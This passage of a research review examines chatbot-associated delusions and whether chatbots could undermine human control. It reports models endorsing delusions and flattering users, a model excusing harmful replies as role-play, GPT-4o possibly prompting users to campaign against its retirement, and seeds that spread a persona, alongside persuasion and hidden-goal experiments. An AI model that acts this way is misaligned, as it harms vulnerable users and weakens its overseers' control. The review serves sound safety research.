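| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 28 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 47.4 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1 | 59.8 | 13.2 | 25.4 | 10.3 |
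| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 47 | 32.1 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | about 67 | 61.9 | 11.4 | 33.7 | 11.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0 | 62.3 | 14.9 | 37.4 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.4 improved more than its average of 15.6 per cent suggests. Most of that average comes from metaphysical themes, which a chatbot can discuss without agreeing that the user is a prophet. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2 per cent of replies, compared with 36.7 per cent for GPT-4o.

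However, a low score for harmful replies doesn't guarantee good ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the lowest delusional average in the table but discouraged self-harm less often than any other model tested.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, though GPT-5.4 later improved on GPT-4o. Larger models were not always better either. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower delusional average than the larger GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a lower one than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

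Some models can also work through a problem in written "reasoning" before they reply. GPT-5.4's delusional average was 2.6 points lower with more reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger Qwen model often used its reasoning to justify a harmful reply as fiction or role-play. In one case, the model wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had made it "alive".

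Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies, because their models came out at different times. That makes sense when comparing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But judging by their version numbers, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 both seem to date from early March 2026, so timing can hardly explain why one endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as the other. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, judged the replies and might have favoured OpenAI's style, but in an earlier check it agreed with human raters about as well as a Gemini judge did.

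Because the researchers chose conversations in which a chatbot had already behaved badly, none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

Other tests rank the models in a similar way. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) used published psychotherapy cases to train a model to imitate people in distress, then had 42 of these simulated users hold long conversations with three chatbots. Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then GPT-4o. All three models were at least a year old when the study appeared in November 2026. *K-Bench* (September 2026) covers mental health risks more generally. The leading models assessed several kinds of risk consistently, while weaker ones persistently asked too little about them.

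### The same model in the app and in the laboratory

DelusionEval tests each model through an API, which bypasses the company's app and any instructions or filters the app adds. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

The researchers wrote 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and fringe science. A language model called Kimi K2 played the user and held one conversation from each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT product and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Each conversation had 20 user messages and 20 replies. For the ChatGPT product, research assistants copied every message across by hand. Each reply was rated for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back.

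In the product, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much through the API as in the product, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved slightly worse in the product than through the API. Researchers therefore can't estimate what users get by simply adjusting API results up or down.

Kirgis and colleagues then compared their October 2025 API results for GPT-5 with August results from another project, SpiralBench, which had used the same 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. The researchers therefore warn that a test can be out of date within weeks, even when the model's name stays the same.

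The reversal may also be independent evidence that OpenAI's update to GPT-5 worked, at least through the API. OpenAI dates the improved version to 3 October, and these tests took place early that month, so they may have used it.

GPT-5 was still far from reliable. In the product, it averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. One simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing while reporting being in an ambulance and arriving at hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly and did not question any of it.

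The numbers are small, and the human raters agreed only moderately. The research assistants also used temporary chats, so the study can't show how the product behaves when it has memories of a user.

### Instructions that make a model safer

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for instructions that would make an existing model safer. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 users based on features of 40 real cases. Each user sent the chatbot 16 messages, becoming more distressed until the last four mentioned self-harm, suicide or hurting someone. The researchers ran matching conversations with and without a delusion.

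Without special instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each confirmed the user's delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of replies, compared with 41 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61 per cent for three smaller models. Anyone can download the other four models and run them outside a company's app, so the researchers tried seven remedies on them. Most remedies had the model write an assessment or some advice to itself before each reply.

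The table shows average results in delusional conversations. The first two scores run from 0 (safest) to 2. The last column is the share of replies during the dangerous final phase that referred the user to help.

| What the model did before replying | Confirmed the delusion | Enabled harm | Directed the user to help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 0.88 | 0.49 | 36% |
| Summarised the conversation | 0.94 | 0.57 | 28% |
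| Wrote advice on how to reply | 0.88 | 0.50 | 34% |
| Assessed the user's distress | 0.83 | 0.45 | 38% |
| Assessed distress and wrote advice | 0.75 | 0.39 | 43% |
| Received fixed safety instructions | 0.75 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Checked for delusions | 0.66 | 0.38 | 39% |
| Checked for delusions and wrote advice | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% |

Only the last method clearly reduced how often the models confirmed delusions, cutting the score by about a third. Even then, the models directed users in danger to help in fewer than half of their replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 98 per cent of replies without any remedy. Instructions can improve a weak model, but here they left it far less safe than a better one.

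Assessing the user's distress didn't help much because the models could already detect it. When asked, they rated the user as at least moderately distressed in 88 to 99 per cent of the final messages in delusional conversations, but often still agreed with the delusion. The advice they gave themselves didn't help much either, since only 3.7 per cent of it mentioned anything related to delusions.

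Aquilina and colleagues think that a model that keeps accepting a user's premises becomes less likely to object later. In a smaller set of conversations, they looked at models that had accepted the premises at least four times in a row. During the dangerous phase, these models directed deluded users to help in 24 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for users who were not deluded. This fits Mehta's finding that a chatbot's delusional replies make further ones more likely, and it is a reason to challenge a delusion early.

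### What too much caution costs

Checking for delusions produces false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of messages from distressed users who had no delusion. One of these users wanted to try sage and lavender oil for her mother, who was in hospital. The model classed this as a spiritual delusion and began questioning her beliefs while she was worried and in the middle of a family argument. OLMo-3-7B instead missed 80 per cent of the delusional messages.

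The best detector in the study, Qwen3-30B, raised false alarms on 3 per cent of messages and missed 21 per cent of delusional ones. If it were equally accurate on ordinary users, and 0.07 per cent of them were deluded, it would wrongly flag about 54 people for every one it flagged correctly. Asking those 54 a gentle question would do them little harm, but lecturing them about psychosis might harm them.

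A model can be safe and still dismiss users' emotions. In delusional conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71 out of 2 for doing this, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. Haiku correctly told one simulated user that it was not conscious and that relying on it while going without sleep was a warning sign, but the user took its bluntness as proof that it cared. GPT-5.5 was about as safe but less dismissive, so a chatbot can sympathise with someone's fear without agreeing that it is justified.

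Companies are also under pressure to make chatbots warmer. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised to deal with "overly cautious or preachy responses" and said users' fondness for the old model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now adjust how warm ChatGPT sounds. Wanting a warmer chatbot is reasonable, but Aquilina and colleagues cite research in which training a model to be warmer also made it more likely to endorse false beliefs.

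Withdrawing a model can hurt people too. People who relied on GPT-4o for support lost it with two weeks' notice, and a user with beliefs like Alex Taylor's might see its retirement as a killing. Some users responded by building their own versions, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to developers through its API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A user who rebuilds it that way may end up with something riskier than what they lost, because GPT-4o rarely suggested outside help when used through the API.

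### Reminders, age limits and laws

Companies and researchers have tested changes to the models far more than changes to the products around them, such as break reminders. OpenAI's safety researchers first suggested these reminders after a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not take up the idea until reports of severe harm emerged months later. ChatGPT began showing the reminders in August 2025, but the announcement included no evidence that they work. Users can dismiss a reminder by pressing "Keep chatting", and a user who believes they must warn the world about broken encryption will probably do so.

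Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, and OpenAI has introduced software in most markets that estimates whether a user is a minor. These limits might have protected Sewell Setzer, who was 14, but they would not help most of the people in the press cases of AI-associated delusions, who were adults. In an experiment, warning labels did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

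Laws on AI companions in New York (effective November 2025) and California (effective January 2026) now require some of these measures. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion is not human, and California requires reminders for minors to take a break. Neither law deals specifically with delusions, and it is less clear how far they cover assistants such as ChatGPT. The cases give some reason to doubt these measures, since Setzer knew that his companion wasn't a real person and ChatGPT repeatedly directed Adam Raine to seek help.

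Forty-two state attorneys general demanded in December 2025 that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs", as Moore and colleagues note. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

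## Can a system that only writes replies direct what people do?

A chatbot can direct some people's actions. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks a reason to contact government agencies and drafted the messages he sent. But in no known case has a chatbot pursued one aim through many people, which directing a society would require.

The cases bear on a wider debate about whether people could lose control of AI. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, describe loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside human control and it is extremely difficult or impossible to recover. They note that other researchers had recognised persuasion as a threat to human control but had not studied it systematically. An argument for including chatbots in this debate goes as follows:

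1. Some accounts of losing control concern AI systems that complete long tasks unaided. A common measure is the task horizon, the length of task a system can complete by itself, counted as the time a skilled person would need.
2. A chatbot that only answers the next message can't complete a long task by itself.
3. People have nevertheless carried out weeks of work, journeys and violence after reading a chatbot's answers.
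4. So a short task horizon does not by itself rule out large effects in the world.

Even if a chatbot had a large effect on its users, that wouldn't show that it directed what they did, since a contaminated medicine can harm thousands of people without directing any of them.

### Where the plans came from

A user who acts after reading a chatbot's answer also hasn't necessarily acted because of it. Jaswant Singh Chail and Alex Taylor, for example, made their own plans. One user in the Stanford logs believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and concluded that its employees had to die. Moore and colleagues describe this as the user's belief and don't say that the chatbot suggested it. A chatbot that approves of such a plan may make the user more likely to carry it out, but it hasn't chosen the target.

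The argument is stronger where the chatbot supplied the aim or the task. Transcripts show this for Brooks, Eugene Torres and Thongbue Wongbandue, and a lawsuit alleges it for Jonathan Gavalas. Brooks's case is the most useful because it lasted three weeks. ChatGPT could not have run that project alone. Brooks sent the emails, told ChatGPT that nobody had answered, and came back for more advice. A task horizon measures what a system can do without that kind of help, so it is a poor guide to what the system can do with a willing person.

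Chatbots also influenced people by disagreeing with them. In the Stanford logs, one user offered a chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that they weren't in danger. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and convinced the user that they were in danger.

A lasting aim is harder to find. Brooks's project went from explaining a theory to breaking encryption to warning the authorities, and when he turned against ChatGPT, it agreed with him. Torres began by wanting to escape a simulation and ended up protecting ChatGPT's morality. Gavalas's case comes closest to showing one, since Gemini allegedly kept sending him on missions to recover the same captive wife after earlier missions had failed. But Gemini could have done this without holding any aim between replies, because the story was already in the conversation and Gavalas himself wanted his wife back.

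### Spiral personas

If many strangers took up the same odd project at a chatbot's suggestion, that would be better evidence of direction. The nearest known example involves Reddit users whose chatbots wrote mystical texts about spirals. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Lopez describes a typical course of events. In April 2025 a user reports having "awakened" their AI, nearly always ChatGPT. In May the user introduces it on Reddit with a long manifesto in its name, and the pair call themselves a "dyad". By June they have a project. Some users write "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar character in other people's chatbots. Others write "spores", which describe one particular character so that it can be restored later. The persona that a user in the Stanford logs pasted into new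 chats was a spore in this sense. Many start online groups or campaign for AI rights. By July the chatbot may be writing almost all the user's comments, and some users copy messages back and forth so that two chatbots can talk to each other.

Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get these ideas into the training data of future models. This is somewhat plausible. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) recounts how academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it, after which language models told users that it was a real disorder. But repeating a false fact is a smaller change than taking on a character, and Lopez gives no example of a manifesto that changed a later model.

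Nicholls and colleagues, citing press reporting, put the number of people in these networks in the thousands. That is many for a movement nobody organised, but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Because Lopez searched for accounts that fitted the pattern, the results can't improve on this estimate, and Lopez's list of who is most prone is only an impression. The list includes people who use psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, people with a mental illness or brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. Lopez considers psychosis the exception among them and many of the cases fairly benign.

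The best evidence of a common cause is that users kept arriving at the same themes. Some were upset to find that other people had "stolen" insights they had reached with their own AI. One explanation is that they were using the same model, GPT-4o, so any tendency it had would appear across their conversations. Users also copied each other. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with somebody else's seed, and when Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, they worked about half the time.

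Neither explanation requires the model to have a goal. A chain letter can reach thousands of homes without anyone directing its spread, because it gives people a reason to copy it.

On a more sceptical reading, the users chose most of this themselves. One commenter says the essay is like describing Christianity as an infectious kind of text without mentioning what Christians believe. The commenter calls the users' behaviour misguided altruism, since someone who thinks they have met a conscious being in trouble has an ordinary reason to post strange messages on its behalf. Lopez agrees that many users acted out of altruism and curiosity, but thinks the AI also gave them an inflated sense of importance.

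Both accounts could be right, since both involve people acting on a belief about what the AI is. They differ mostly on who introduced that belief, and Lopez had too few transcripts to settle it. Lopez inferred from users' earlier posts that most were unlikely to have begun such a project alone, but people do take up unexpected interests. The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* points out that the comparison with parasites has mostly been descriptive and asks what it would predict.

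The activity slowed in August 2025, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This suggests that the activity depended heavily on that model. But paying users had GPT-4o back within days, and online crazes fade anyway.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

According to Lopez, GPT-4o itself "inspired" the campaign that brought it back that month. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's similar warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If that happened, a chatbot influenced its maker's decision about whether to keep running it, which would be a small example of AI text weakening human control.

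Two studies examined what the campaigners wrote. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days, written by only 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or similar purposes. One user wrote of a character called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Posts that called the change forced or imposed were more than three times as likely as most others to demand rights or a say in the decision, though only 31 posts used such strong language. Lai thinks the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into collective protest.

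In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model users were trying to save. Among posts that gave a reason, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the style or quality of the replies, and 29 per cent users' rights. A post could count under two reasons.

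Some of the anger was about safety measures. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch away from the user's chosen model during sensitive or emotional conversations. About 8 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about such interventions.

Even if GPT-4o had only about 100,000 daily users in early 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates, far more people used it than posted under the hashtag.

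None of this shows that GPT-4o's replies asked anyone to campaign for it. The most suggestive evidence comes from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". In messages reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), roon describes receiving requests to bring the model back, many of them "clearly written by 4o". But someone who uses ChatGPT for most of their writing would probably use it for a complaint too. Roon wasn't neutral either, and that November wrote of hoping the model "dies soon", according to Wu. Researchers would need the conversations behind such messages to see whether the idea of saving the model first appeared in the user's messages or in GPT-4o's replies.

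People also had ordinary reasons to object to GPT-4o's retirement. In its survey of 604 people, the #keep4o movement presents the model as an accessibility aid whose loss would particularly harm people with disabilities. A campaign's own survey will mostly reach people who already like the model, but people can protest losing something useful without being deluded or manipulated.

After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would watch how many people used the model in deciding when to retire it. Under a policy like that, models that people grow attached to will tend to stay available longer, even if the models don't aim for this.

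### What experiments on persuasion add

As far as anyone knows, nobody had instructed the chatbots in these cases to persuade the user of anything. Experiments test what models can do when they are told to persuade.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and discussed something neutral with the control group. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

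The combinations of model and instructions that changed people's attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitude change and signing were largely unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, filling the conversation with information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

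The AI affected signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. It proposed an act that suited an aim they already had, as ChatGPT did with Torres.

AI can also do better than professional persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), canvassers from a British fundraising firm shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, and the shift from AI was 5.9 points larger. When participants could give away a £1 bonus, AI raised the share they gave by 21.3 points, 14.7 more than the canvassers did. The exchanges were in writing, which may have disadvantaged the canvassers, who usually persuade by talking.

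Signing a petition takes a minute and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little, so these results can't show how many people would stop taking medication or leave home because of a chatbot. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely between studies, possibly because the studies differed in subject and in how interactive the exchange was. Participants in the petition study were also paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a survey is getting people to engage at all. Popular chatbots mostly don't face that obstacle, because their users come back voluntarily.

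It isn't clear who is most susceptible to persuasion by a chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played a language model in training. The lesson improved their knowledge of AI and made them harder to persuade, but neither their knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted who was persuaded. The study also suggests that tests of how well one model persuades another may overstate how easily people are persuaded, at least for requests for money.

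Personal information about a user may help a chatbot persuade them. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), GPT-4 was more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, but in another study, tailoring political messages to individuals added little to their persuasiveness. People who confide in a chatbot for months give it far more information than the participants in these experiments did.

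### Objections to the argument

The known cases probably don't show that a model held a goal, because a model that was only continuing a story could have written the same messages. That is a good reason not to describe them as AI trying to take control. It doesn't affect the narrower point about task horizons, because Brooks wrote to the National Security Agency whether or not ChatGPT had a goal.

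A goal can also come from outside the model. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden goal. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Whoever runs a popular chatbot could give it a goal in the same way. That person would still control the AI, but the users would lose control. Training can also produce something like a goal by accident. The same paper cites research in which models trained to win users' approval learned to target the people who were easiest to manipulate.

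A related objection is that the acts served no AI's interest. No model gained anything when Torres stopped his medication. The exceptions are the seeds, the campaigns for AI rights and for GPT-4o, and Gavalas's alleged missions to free Gemini. These aren't good evidence that a model has interests, because fiction about AIs that long for freedom could explain why chatbots write about such themes. They still matter, because a seed or a successful campaign can help a model's behaviour survive even if the model has no interest in surviving.

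Critics can also point out that those affected were few and often unwell. Chandra and colleagues quote Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". That answers the point about numbers well if the worry is public health, but less well if the worry is control, because a million people with different delusions would not push society in any particular direction. Illness is only a partial explanation, since Brooks had no psychiatric diagnosis and the petition experiments recruited people from the general public.

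The hardest objection to answer is that a chatbot that can persuade one person to do one thing may still be unable to steer a society. To do that, it would have to push many people the same way for a long time, while their friends, the press and rival chatbots told them otherwise. The spiral personas show that one model can give thousands of people similar ideas without its makers fully realising it. Roon wrote that "strange things" had been happening on a scale that became apparent only when OpenAI tried to remove GPT-4o. But those users had little effect on anyone else. Moderators of ordinary forums quickly removed their posts, and many of the users retreated to forums of their own. The campaign to keep GPT-4o had more success, but delayed the model's retirement by only about six months.
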